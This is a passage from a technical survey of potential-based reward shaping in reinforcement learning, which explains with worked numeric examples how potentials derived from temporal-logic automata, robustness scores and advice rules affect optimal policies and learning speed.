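An agent that picks up the key, takes one more step and then finishes gets a discounted shaping total of 45 − 0.9 × 5 − 0.81 × 50 = 45 − 4.5 − 40.5 = 0. Picking up the key and dropping it again also gives 45 − 0.9 × 50 = 0. The agent now gains nothing from the loop, and the trip to the door still earns 0.81 × 100 = 81, as in the original task.

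Subtracting 50 points at the last step does not make it better for the agent to avoid finishing. Suppose the reward at the door were only 40, so that the last step earned 40 − 50 = −10. An agent that kept the key forever would instead lose 5 points at every step, for a discounted total of −5 / (1 − 0.9) = −50. Finishing is still better by 40 points, which is exactly the reward at the door.

### What the theorem leaves open

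Under the theorem, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even when the original reward contains mistakes. If the 50 points for each pickup are part of the original reward, no potential can remove the loop, because shaping changes the returns of 263 and 131 by the same amount. Similarly, if the original reward has no penalty for nails, a potential can steer the agent away from them during training, but the best policy will still take the agent over them. A designer who wants the trained agent to obey the nail rule has to change the reward or use a shield.

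The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. Suppose the designer swaps the potentials, with 50 for states without the key and 0 for states with it. The agent now loses 50 points when it picks up the key, which discourages it from doing so, but the best policy is the same as before. A learner that is certain to converge will still find that policy if it trains for long enough, but this may take much longer than the designer's training run.

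Bahrpeyma finds much less theory on when shaping helps than on when it is safe. Laud and DeJong argue that good shaping shortens the wait between a decision and the next informative reward. When that wait is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task, not that of the whole environment. Gupta and colleagues prove that certain shaped rewards reduce the experience a novelty-seeking exploration method needs.

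### Why the potential must be zero at the end

In an episode that stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and it depends on where the agent stops and therefore on what it did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can mislead the agent, using an example with two final states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, moving to the first yields 1,000γ in the shaped task, and moving to the second yields 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore chooses the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers almost every value that people use.

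Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step. The same problem then occurs one step earlier, because the states just before the end can also have unequal potentials. Setting Φ(s_N) = 0 does work, because the last shaping reward then takes away whatever potential the agent has built up. The shaping total is then −Φ(s₀) for every episode, as in a task without an end.

The correction also has to apply when a time limit stops the episode. In the original grid, where γ is 1 and every step costs a point, a good route has a return of 961. Suppose the designer gives states with the key a potential of 2,000 and sets the potential to zero at the door, but not when the episode times out after 500 steps. An agent that fetches the key and then wanders on bare floor until time runs out gets 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 points. This is more than the good route earns, so the agent has no reason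 to go to the door. Grześ points out that a state needs a potential of zero only in episodes that stop there, and can keep its usual potential in others.

### Reading potentials off an automaton

So far the designer has had to invent the potentials. A temporal rule gives a more systematic way to choose them, because its automaton already tracks progress toward satisfying the rule. The designer can assign a potential Φ(s, q) to each state (s, q) of the product, and the theorem still applies.

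Ng and colleagues tried a similar idea without automata. Their agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. They started from an estimate t of the number of steps to the goal, treated the five stages as equally long, and gave a state with n flags collected the potential

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5.

The 0.5 places the agent halfway through its current stage. With t = 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with every flag. Real stages are rarely the same length, but even this rough guess made the agent learn faster.

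Camacho and colleagues use a program to derive the potentials from the automaton. The simplest method finds the fewest transitions from each state to an accepting state and gives a higher potential to states that need fewer. For their medication robot, the potentials could be 0 before lunch, 50 after lunch and 100 once the patient has taken the pill. Without discounting, the robot gains 50 at each of the two transitions and loses 100 at the end of the day. The key-then-door machine could use the same potentials, except that the last has to be 0 instead of 100 because the episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the door.

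Another method penalizes the agent as soon as it reaches a dead end. It gives dead ends a potential of 0 and every other state the same positive potential. If that potential is 100 for the nail machine and γ is 1, the agent loses an extra 100 points the first time it steps on a nail. An agent that never steps on a nail loses the same 100 points at the end of the episode, when its potential drops to zero. The penalty therefore does not change the best policy, unlike the earlier 100-point bonus for avoiding nails.

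A designer can also reward early progress more by multiplying the potentials by the fraction of time left, (T − k)/T, where k is the number of steps so far and T is the time limit. In a 100-step episode, a potential of 50 is worth 40 at step 20 and 20 at step 60. Every potential reaches zero at the time limit, so episodes that run out of time need no separate correction.

These potentials change during the episode, but Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policy stays the same if the program uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Bahrpeyma warns that learning from stored experience can break this pairing. If the potentials have changed since a step took place and the program updates only one of the two, they no longer cancel.

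### Value iteration on the reward machine

In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho and colleagues calculate potentials from the rewards in the machine instead of counting transitions. Like Corazza and colleagues, they assume that the agent can bring about any transition. They use value iteration, which recalculates the best-case value v of each machine state until the values stop changing.

In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. With γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 at the start, 1 once the agent has coffee, and 0 after it delivers the coffee or steps on a decoration. They use −v as the potential rather than v, and the table compares the two signs.

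| Move | Task reward | Extra reward if Φ = −v | Extra reward if Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any other step, before the coffee | 0 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Pick up the coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step on a decoration, before the coffee | 0 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Any other step, with the coffee | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Step on a decoration, with the coffee | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Deliver the coffee | 1 | +1 | −1 |

With their sign, an agent without coffee earns 0.9 for stepping on a decoration, which ruins the task. Camacho and colleagues note that it earns this only once and nothing afterwards. The theorem guarantees that the step brings no advantage over other behaviour, since an agent that walks around forever also collects 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9.

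The minus sign was chosen to encourage the agent to complete the task, and it does double the reward for delivery, from 1 to 2. But picking up the coffee, the only intermediate step that counts as progress, earns less than a move that makes no progress. The plus sign looks like the more natural choice because it gives 0 for every move on the ideal path and a loss for everything else.

Their version still helped when they added it to QRM, the algorithm that learns a policy for each state of the machine. They ran each method 30 times in three environments. The addition significantly improved results in the office grid and in a larger grid based on Minecraft, but made no difference in the third environment, where the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a continuous space. This was the only test that used a neural network instead of a table, and Camacho and colleagues did not explain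 the result.

### Course planning and wildfires

Shaping produced its clearest gains in planning programs. Camacho and colleagues tested four versions of PROST, a planner that simulates possible futures and favours those with the most reward, along with a more basic planner called UCT. In one problem, the agent had to pass every course in a degree, taking each one only after its prerequisites. Passing depended partly on chance, and the only reward came after the last course. The potential rose evenly with the number of courses passed and fell to zero if the agent broke the prerequisite order.

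The table shows how many of 30 runs earned the reward, first without and then with shaping.

| Planner | 3 years of 3 courses | 4 years of 2 | 4 years of 3 | 4 years of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROST, iterative deepening search | 30 → 30 | 30 → 30 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 30 |
| PROST, depth-first search | 30 → 30 | 30 → 30 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 30 |
| PROST, 2014 competition version | 2 → 30 | 30 → 30 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 30 |
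| PROST, 2011 competition version | 27 → 30 | 30 → 30 | 2 → 30 | 0 → 30 |
| Basic UCT | 0 → 29 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 29 | 0 → 30 |

On the largest problem, with 16 courses, all four versions of PROST succeeded in 0 of 30 runs without shaping and in all 30 with it. Without shaping, they could not look far enough ahead to find any reward, so they chose their first courses more or less at random, and a wrong early choice made the reward impossible to earn. With shaping, each course passed in the right order raised the reward immediately, so even the basic planner, which looked only three steps ahead, could use the reward to choose courses.

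These programs had a complete model of the problem, including the chance of passing each course, and used it to simulate what would happen rather than learning by trial and error. A learning agent would first have to discover the effects of its actions, so the jump from 0 to 30 does not predict how much shaping would help it. The problem also suits the method unusually well, because each course is a clear step forward and the steps are of similar size.

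In a second problem, a fire spread at random through a grid of nine cells, and the planner could try to put it out in one cell per turn. Over ten turns, it earned 100 points for each cell that was never on fire for more than two turns in a row. The potential was 100 for each rule whose automaton was in an accepting state. With shaping, the four versions of PROST averaged between 617 and 637 points. Without it, they ran out of their 512 megabytes of memory because they had to search so many futures before finding a reward. Shaping raised the basic planner's score from 423 to 527, while doing nothing earned 263. Some rules could fail however well the planner acted, so shaping helped with choosing which cells to save as well as with reaching a single distant goal.

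### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains what a potential contributes to a learning agent by comparing two Q-learning agents. The first receives shaped rewards and starts with all its estimates at 0. The second receives only the original rewards, but its estimate for every action in state s starts at Φ(s).

After the same step, the first agent changes its estimate by a fraction α of

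r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The second agent's estimates are higher by Φ(s′) in the new state and by Φ(s) in the old one. Putting these higher estimates into the ordinary update gives the same expression. The two agents therefore make identical changes after every step, and their estimates for a state always differ by that state's potential. This difference is the same for every action, so an agent that chooses actions only by comparing them with each other behaves the same either way. The usual methods work like this, including taking the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one occasionally.

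Shaping with the key potentials is therefore the same as starting the agent with an estimate of 50 points for every state in which it holds the key. The agent then gradually revises these estimates through experience. For an agent that stores its estimates in a table, Wiewiora recommends using the potentials as starting values and leaving the rewards unchanged.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) concludes from this equivalence that shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged. That is true compared with an agent that starts from the same guess, but shaping can still give a large advantage to an agent that starts at zero.

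The equivalence also explains how a bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a single goal, an agent whose starting estimates are too low may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the task to find the goal even once. In deterministic environments, starting estimates that are too high avoid this, because everything the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to something new. For the same reason, R-MAX keeps its optimistic exploration if the potential of a state is never below its true value, a condition that Grześ credits to Asmuth and colleagues.

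The result does not hold for potentials that change over time, such as those that shrink with the time left, although the best policy still stays the same under them. It also doesn't carry over automatically to neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state affects others. Setting a network's starting estimates is difficult, so adding the extra reward may be the only practical way to give an agent that uses one a first guess.

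### Scale and offset

Adding the same number to every potential does not change the best policy, but it can determine whether the agent makes use of the shaping. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) starts with a seemingly ideal case, in which an agent has to cross a 25-by-25 grid and the potential of each square is its true value under the best policy. Every correct step then has a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every wrong step has a negative one, so the agent only needs to find the steps with a reward of 0.

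How well the agent learned depended on its starting estimates. When they were all 1 or all −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they were all 0, it performed well quickly but took much longer to settle, because an untried action looked just as good as a correct one. Starting slightly pessimistically, at −0.01, solved this problem.

The reason lies in the first update. If every estimate starts at Q₀, trying an action raises its estimate only if

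shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀.

In the key example, with γ = 0.9 and Q₀ = 0, picking up the key (+45) raises the estimate and waiting with it (−5) lowers it, as the designer intended. With Q₀ = −100, the threshold for raising the estimate is −10, so even waiting raises it, and the agent tends to keep waiting. With Q₀ = 1,000, the threshold is 100, so even picking up the key lowers the estimate.

Müller and Kudenko correct for this by shifting the potential of every state, except where an episode ends, by

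b / (γ − 1), where b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

and r is the reward for an ordinary step. Suppose that every step in the key example costs 1 point and the estimates start at 0. Then b = 1 and the shift is −10, so the potentials become −10 without the key and 40 with it. Each ordinary step now earns 1 extra point, which cancels the cost of the step. Walking around without the key again has a shaped reward of 0, and picking up the key again earns 45.

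Because the potential at the end must stay at 0, the shift adds 10 points to the reward for the last step, whether the agent reaches the door or runs out of time. This effect cancels out over a whole episode, but until the agent has learned that, it may prefer to end the episode early, particularly when episodes are short.

Multiplying the potentials by a constant cannot solve the same problem, because their size is limited. If the estimates start at 0, the potential just before the goal has to be smaller than the reward for reaching it. When the reward for reaching the door was 40 and the key had a potential of 50, the shaped reward for the last step was −10. Finishing was still the best policy, but an agent that reached the door for the first time would lower its estimate for that step below 0 and tend to avoid it.

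A potential that rises gradually can also give correct steps a negative extra reward. With positive potentials and γ below 1, a step forward earns a positive extra reward only if it raises the potential by more than (1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s). At a potential of 50 and γ = 0.9, that is about 5.6 points. If each square closer to the door adds only 1 point, a correct step earns 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1. A wrong step earns −5.9, so the agent can still tell which is better, but only after trying both.

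Müller and Kudenko confirmed that the shift matters in grids and in two standard control tasks with neural networks: balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster than ordinary shaped rewards did, but the results depended much less on the size of the extra rewards.

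## Rewarding partial progress when the steps are unequal

A potential based on an automaton's state measures progress in transitions, but one transition can take three actions or three thousand. If the key is three steps from the start and the designer moves the door 3,000 steps from the key, the key-then-door automaton stays the same because it doesn't represent distance. Let the potential be 0 without the key, 50 with it and 0 at the end. With γ = 1, the agent gets a shaping reward of 50 for picking up the key, then 0 at every step until it reaches the door. A smaller γ turns the 0 into a small loss, but the loss is the same on every square, so it doesn't guide the agent toward the door.

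An agent that moves at random gets about √n squares from its starting point in n steps. It needs roughly nine steps to get three squares away and nine million to get 3,000 squares away. It also has to land on the one square with the door.

Rewarding each stage works well when the agent can complete the stage by chance. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, trained agents to fetch a key and open a door on grids from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12. On the largest grid, agents with a reward machine averaged a reward of 0.979 and needed 27 steps, while agents with only the ordinary reward averaged 0.197 and 926 steps. Each average covers five runs, and the spread suggests that one agent with the ordinary reward succeeded and four failed. Agents with the ordinary reward did just as badly on the smallest grid but well on the 7-by-7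 one, so the results are weak evidence of how difficulty grows with grid size.

### Raising the reward where the agent is stuck

Unequal stages can also make the wrong first step look best. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) describes a robot that has 25 steps to collect an orange and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. The paper's program estimates the difficulty of each transition from the formula alone by counting the combinations of propositions that trigger it. Three colours give eight combinations, and four of them include the missing flag, so the last transition has a difficulty of log₂(8/4) = 1. The start is at distance 2 from completion, and the one-flag stage is at distance 1. The reward for a transition is the drop in distance, so each flag earns 1.

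The table shows the returns of three routes with γ = 0.9. The returns in the middle column include a small penalty for every step that stays in the same stage.

| Route | Reward for progress | With the penalty | Reward for progress after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue flag after 10 steps, then time runs out | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 |
| Orange flag after 16 steps, another blue flag 4 steps later | 0.34 | −1.33 | 13.85 |
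| Yellow flag after 5 steps, which ends the episode | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |

At first the agent prefers the nearby blue flag, although that route can't finish the task. The penalty makes the problem worse, because the agent's best option is then to touch the yellow flag and end the episode.

After every N episodes, the program measures how often the agent completes the task. If the rate is below a threshold, it adds a number θ to the distance of the furthest stage the agent has reached and of every stage behind it. With θ = 100, the one-flag stage moves from distance 1 to 101 and the start from 2 to 102. The agent still earns 1 for reaching the first flag but now earns 101 for the second, so the route that completes the task has a return of 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ × 101 = 13.85.

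This method replaces the original reward, so it loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Kwon and colleagues instead prove that, after some number of updates, at least one optimal policy for the revised reward gets as far through the task as any policy can. A stage counts as reached if the policy has any chance of reaching it. In a random environment, a policy that finishes the task once in a thousand runs therefore counts the same as one that always finishes.

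Replacing the reward helps when the task can't be completed. If a robot has to bring coffee to an office and the office is blocked, the reward for finishing is always 0. Potential-based shaping adds the same total for every policy, so fetching the coffee scores no better than doing nothing. Under the revised reward, fetching the coffee still scores higher than doing nothing.

The experiments in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* covered an office grid, a taxi, floating coloured balls and a running robot, with 10 trials for each method. Each task had a deterministic version, a noisy one and an impossible one. Agents generally learned faster with the revised rewards than with reward machines that used potential-based shaping, most clearly in the impossible versions. The exception was the noisy office, where the agent may have repeated the nearby-flag mistake by settling on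 a nearby coffee machine that made the rest of its route longer. The reward updates did not correct this.

The designer also has to choose N, which sets how often updates occur. Frequent updates helped in impossible tasks and longer intervals helped in possible ones, but the designer may not know whether a task is possible. The updates do nothing for the distant door, because an agent that never reaches it never receives the larger reward.

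Agents can also get stuck because a halfway stage pays too well. In another test by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, a cart balancing a pole had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some agents stayed on the left and collected about 800 points per episode, when about 3,000 were possible. The researchers added a rule in signal temporal logic, with the time limits in brackets:

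EVENTUALLY[100, 200] ALWAYS[0, 300] (x < 0).

Under this rule, the program ends any episode in which the cart begins a 300-step stay on the left between steps 100 and 200. With the rule in place, all ten runs reached about 3,000 points. However, someone had to notice the failure and describe it first, and the rule would also cut off a good policy that needed a long stay on the left.

### Treating the automaton as a small reward process

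*Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) keeps potentials but corrects them using experience. It treats the automaton as a Markov reward process, which has random transitions and rewards but no actions, and uses the value of each automaton state in this process as its potential.

The program starts by assuming that all the transitions the automaton allows from a state are equally likely. Take a machine for "key, then door, with no nails on the way". From each unfinished stage, the agent can stay, move on or hit the dead end, each with an assumed probability of 1/3. The finished stage pays 1 at every step forever, so with γ = 0.99 it is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Discounting applies only in accepting states, so a slow success counts as much as a quick one. The value of having the key is then

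v₁ = ⅓ × v₁ + ⅓ × 100 + ⅓ × 0,

which gives v₁ = 50. The same calculation gives 25 for the start. Picking up the key therefore earns 25, and a step on nails loses 25 before the key and 50 after it.

These assumed odds provide a signal before the first success. If the program estimated the odds from experience alone, every value would be 0 until the agent first reached the door. Camacho and colleagues' assumption that the agent can bring about any transition would not work here either, because with no discounting before the finish, every stage that can still lead to success would be worth 100, and picking up the key would earn no reward.

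The program treats its assumption as a fixed number of imaginary observations, 1,000 per state in the grid experiments, and adds real ones as they arrive. Suppose the agent steps on nails 2,000 times after getting the key and never reaches the door. The door and the nails each began with 333 imaginary observations, so v₁ falls to

100 × 333 / (333 + 2,333) ≈ 12.5.

This calculation excludes steps that stay within the stage, so the values depend on the risk of failure rather than the distance. A door 3,000 steps away is worth as much as one three steps away, unless the longer walk causes more failures.

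Bagatella and colleagues prove that a policy optimal with the extra rewards is also optimal without them, provided that it keeps visiting accepting states forever. Chance can break this condition. Suppose the floor is slippery and only 40% of walks from the key to the door avoid the nails. With the extra rewards, an agent that always tries for the door has an expected return of 0.4 × 100 − 25 = 15, while an agent that fetches the key safely and then stands still forever gets 50 − 25 = 25. If failures reduce the 50 to 40, the two policies only tie at 15.

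The method improved exploration in grids, and its advantage grew when corridors were longer or when the agent had to visit more or larger zones. Results were noisier on simulated robots, including one with four legs and 12 joints. The method roughly matched the stronger alternatives on easier tasks and tended to beat them on harder ones. Bagatella and colleagues do not expect it to help when random exploration fails to trigger any automaton transition, as with an agent that must reach a distant door.

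A finer record of progress gives more chances to reward the agent. Brindise and colleagues' tracker marks each part of a rule true, false or open. For ALWAYS (if a, then NEXT b), it has up to 3⁵ = 243 combinations per time step, while the automaton has four states. Brindise and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only for combinations it has not produced before, so that it looks for different ways to do the task. This bonus can change the best policy because it is not a difference in potential. The computation required can also grow with the square of the episode's length. If the only missing event is reaching the door, the finer record does not change while the agent is on its way there.

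### Rules with degrees of truth

To guide the agent between transitions, the program has to measure something that changes from step to step. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used a score called the robustness degree. The condition "distance < 1" scores 1 minus the distance, so the score is positive when the condition is true and negative when it is false, and its size shows the margin. NOT reverses the sign, AND takes the lower score, and OR takes the higher. EVENTUALLY takes the highest score over time, and ALWAYS takes the lowest.

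Consider the rule EVENTUALLY (distance to door < 1) AND ALWAYS (distance to nails > 2) on an episode with three steps:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to door | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Score for the door | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| Distance to nearest nail | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Score for the nails | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The EVENTUALLY part scores −2 and the ALWAYS part scores 1. AND takes the lower, so the episode scores −2. Ending one square closer to the door would have scored −1. Failed episodes can now get different scores, which gives the agent something to learn from. Keeping further away from the nails would not have changed the episode's score, because AND uses only the lowest score.

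Li, Vasile and Belta gave this score as a single reward at the end of each episode. They trained a simulated arm with three joints to reach a goal and avoid two obstacles, making 200 updates with 20 episodes of 200 steps each. This arm learned faster and reached higher robustness than arms trained with hand-made rewards, one of which used distances. However, robustness was also the measure of success, and only the first arm had trained on it.

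Maximizing average robustness can favor a policy that satisfies the rule less often. A policy that always satisfies the rule with a margin of 1 averages 1, while one that scores 5 in half its episodes and −1 in the rest averages 2, even though it breaks the rule half the time.

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, give the agent a score between 0 and 1 at every step. Their monitor stores the highest and lowest scores so far in registers, and its size grows only linearly with the formula. In the pole-balancing task, "balanced" scores

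(0.209 − |angle|) / 0.209,

with the angle in radians, so a tilt of 0.05 scores 0.76. If the pole tilts to 0.15, which scores 0.28, ALWAYS balanced cannot score above 0.28 for the rest of the episode. Two upright poles can therefore earn different rewards because of their histories, and the agent's state has to include the registers. Adalat and Belardinelli's formal product includes only the environment's state and the monitor's stage.

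They compared graded rules with true-or-false rules and hand-made rewards in 12 environments. The table gives the average task completion during training for five of them.

| Environment | Hand-made reward | True-or-false rule | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
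| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded rule beat the true-or-false one everywhere except in Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, but often by only a point or two. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that simple distances in grids ignore obstacles. If the agent is two squares from the door but on the wrong side of a wall, EVENTUALLY keeps the score already reached, and that score doesn't improve during the detour until the agent is less than two squares from the door.

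The monitor's reward also replaces the original one, and the agent receives it for being near the goal as well as for reaching it. Suppose an agent next to the door scores 0.9 per step, and reaching the door scores 1 and ends the episode. The agent then gets more reward by waiting. Using the score as a potential would remove this incentive, provided that the agent's state includes the registers.

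### Rules with deadlines

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) combines graded conditions with clocks. Whenever the agent triggers a deadline, the program adds an entry with a new clock to a memory list. The entries share a total weight of 1, and the reward at each step is the total weight in accepting states multiplied by a constant, which is 0.1 in the paper's example.

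In that example, the agent has to get within 1 of position 4 and return within one time unit whenever it leaves this region afterwards. At position 3.1, just inside the region, the program counts the agent as 60% inside and 40% outside. Half of the 40% is still used to monitor for later departures, and the other half starts a clock. The accepting weight is therefore 0.8, and the reward is 0.08. Two observations later, a clock has run out with a weight of 0.1 unresolved. That weight moves permanently to a rejecting state, so the reward can no longer exceed 0.09.

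Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the rule with probability 1. When no policy can reach an expected return of 1, the policy with the highest return is not necessarily the one most likely to satisfy the rule.

The tests used a cart with a pole and four simulated robots, with five runs of 400,000 steps each. The agent had to move a signal above 3 and later below −3, while keeping it between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the signal to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit. The competing agents received robustness rewards and had either the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values or a network with memory. They did much worse once the deadline applied, while the new method satisfied the rule in nearly every episode.

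A version with true-or-false conditions satisfied the rule about as often as the graded version, and grading mainly widened the margin by which the rule was satisfied. This suggests that remembering stages and deadlines mattered more than partial credit. Partial credit for a target began only after the signal entered the target region, so it didn't help the signal get there. The researchers had scaled each signal so that the targets were reachable.

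### Choosing by what can be measured

If the designer can measure the remaining walking distance, the simplest remedy is to use its negative as a potential. In the grid with the distant door, this potential is −3,003 at the start, −3,000 at the key and 0 at the door. With γ = 1, every correct step earns 1 extra point and every step in the wrong direction loses 1. A potential based on straight-line distance is also safe, although walls make it a poor guide.

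When the designer can observe only whether propositions are true, potentials from the automaton are the safest choice, and Bagatella and colleagues' version can adjust them when some stages often end in failure. If the task may be impossible and partial completion is useful, Kwon and colleagues' method fits better because the designer then wants a different objective. For deadlines or safety margins, the clock-based machine suits tasks where the agent can already reach the target regions by chance.

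A designer with no measure of distance can still add landmarks. If the route to the distant door passes through a doorway every 100 steps, adding a proposition for each doorway divides the 3,000-step stage into 30 shorter stages. By the same rough estimate as before, each stage takes about 10,000 random steps, so the total is about 300,000 instead of nine million.

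## Shaping with advice that may be wrong

Much of what people know about a task is only roughly true. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that earns reward for finding rubbish in a building. People tend to leave rubbish where they have been, so the robot's owner might give it the rule ALWAYS visible(human), which tells it to keep a person in view. This helps early in training because the robot soon discovers where rubbish appears. But a robot that always followed the rule would let rubbish pile up in the other rooms.

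Jiang and colleagues build a potential from the rule rather than a shield, which would enforce it permanently. The robot therefore starts by following the rule and departs from it wherever experience shows that another behavior yields more reward.

### Average reward

The cleaning task never ends, and discounting can work poorly in such tasks. Suppose the robot can stay in a room that yields 0.5 points per step or walk for 30 steps to a room that yields 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value of staying is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, while that of walking to the distant room is 0.9³⁰ × 6 ≈ 0.25. A robot that maximizes discounted reward therefore stays, although walking would yield more total points within a few hundred steps.

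Jiang and colleagues therefore judge a policy by its average reward per step, ρ, which is the limit of

(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁) / n

as n grows, in expectation. The 30-step walk has no effect on this limit. To compare single actions, the agent estimates a differential value Q(s, a), the expected sum of (reward − ρ) after taking action a in state s. The learning method, differential Q-learning, computes an error after every step,

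r − ρ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and moves its estimates of Q(s, a) and ρ by small fractions of that error.

### From the rule to a potential

Camacho and colleagues' potentials depend only on the automaton's state. For this rule, the potentials would distinguish only between states where the robot sees the human and states where it doesn't, so the robot would get no signal until it had lost the human. Jiang and colleagues look further ahead. If the human is next to a doorway and the robot is far down the corridor, the robot has broken no rule, but it will lose sight of the human if the human steps through the door.

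Their program computes the almost-sure winning region W, the set of all state-action pairs after which the robot can still be certain of keeping the rule forever, whatever the human does. It finds W by the same kind of repeated marking that produces a shield and, as with a shield, needs to know which states can follow each action but not how likely they are.

The potential is

Φ(s, a) = C if (s, a) is in W, and d(s, a) otherwise,

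where C is any constant and d is any function that always stays below C. For the robot that follows the human, C is 1 and d is minus the distance to the nearest state in W. If the human is out of view, the program can't compute W and uses −6. Losing sight of the human from inside W therefore costs the robot 7 points, and getting back into W earns the 7 points back, so it can't profit from repeatedly losing and finding the human.

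Unlike the potentials in the previous sections, this one depends on the action as well as the state, so the robot can get a signal about a risky move before the move goes wrong.

The construction works for any safety rule, but the resulting potential may depend on the past. For example, under the rule "once the robot has been in the workshop, it never enters the nursery", whether the robot may enter the nursery depends on where it has been. Jiang and colleagues use only invariant rules, which have the form ALWAYS p, where p concerns only the current step. These rules guarantee a potential that depends only on the current state and action, which is enough for their purposes because the task's reward also depends only on those. "Key, then door" is not a safety rule, so the method can't replace the stage-by-stage potentials of the previous sections.

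### Adding the potential back

The extra reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ is

F = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a),

where a* is the best action in s′ under the original reward. The agent doesn't know a*, so it uses its current best estimate.

For a policy that always takes a*, the potentials cancel from one step to the next, as they do under discounting. The shaping rewards over n steps add up to the last potential minus the first. This total divided by n goes to zero as n grows, so shaping does not change the average reward of the original best policy. For other policies the potentials may not cancel, because the agent gains the potential of a* when it arrives in a state but loses the potential of the action it takes there. Another policy could therefore be best in the shaped task.

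Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by recovering the original task's values instead of looking for the best policy in the shaped task. They prove that Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), where Q is the value in the original task, solves the learning equation for the shaped rewards. The agent learns these differences and adds Φ back before it compares actions. The table uses invented numbers to show why this matters.

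| Case | Action | True value | Potential | Learned value | Learned value + potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Follow the human | 3 | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| Advice is right | Sweep the corridor | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Advice is wrong | Follow the human | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Advice is wrong | Sweep the corridor | 3 | −1 | 4 | **3** |

An agent that compared only the learned values would sweep the corridor in both cases, even when the advice to follow the human is right. If it adds the potential back to those values, it chooses correctly in both.

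The same algebra explains how the advice loses its influence. Let P(s, a) be the learned value plus the potential. Substituting P into the error for the shaped rewards gives

r − ρ + P(s′, a*) − P(s, a),

which is the ordinary error with no shaping in it. If the learned values start at 0, P starts at Φ. For an agent that stores its estimates in a table, the method is thus the same as starting the estimates at Φ and leaving the rewards alone, much as Wiewiora found for discounted tasks. The rule supplies a first guess about each action, and experience then corrects it.

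### Kitchens, corridors and a moving human

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with a shield built from the same rule and with differential Q-learning without advice. The cleaning robot could move up to three squares per step and see up to five squares away. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

In the simplest test, the rule was ALWAYS kitchen. The squares that could get dirty did so at rates of once every 10 to 20 steps, and a dirty square had a 20% chance per step of becoming clean on its own. The shield allowed only actions that kept the robot in the kitchen or brought it closer. When only the kitchen got dirty, the shielded robot did well from the start, and the robot with shaped rewards soon caught up. Both learned much faster than the robot without advice.

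The researchers then let some squares in the corridor get dirty too, which made the rule suboptimal. The shielded robot again did better than the unadvised one at first, but it never discovered the dirt in the corridor. The shaped robot also beat the unadvised one early on, and it learned to sweep the corridor as well as the kitchen.

The rule about the human was harder to follow. The human wandered at random between the corridor and one room, moving one square per step, and their current square had a 20% chance of needing cleaning. When rubbish appeared nowhere else, the shielded robot did best over the 100,000 steps of training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the shaped robot, whose lower score doesn't show that it had learned a worse policy. It kept choosing some actions at random throughout, and a random move that lost the human lowered its score a lot.

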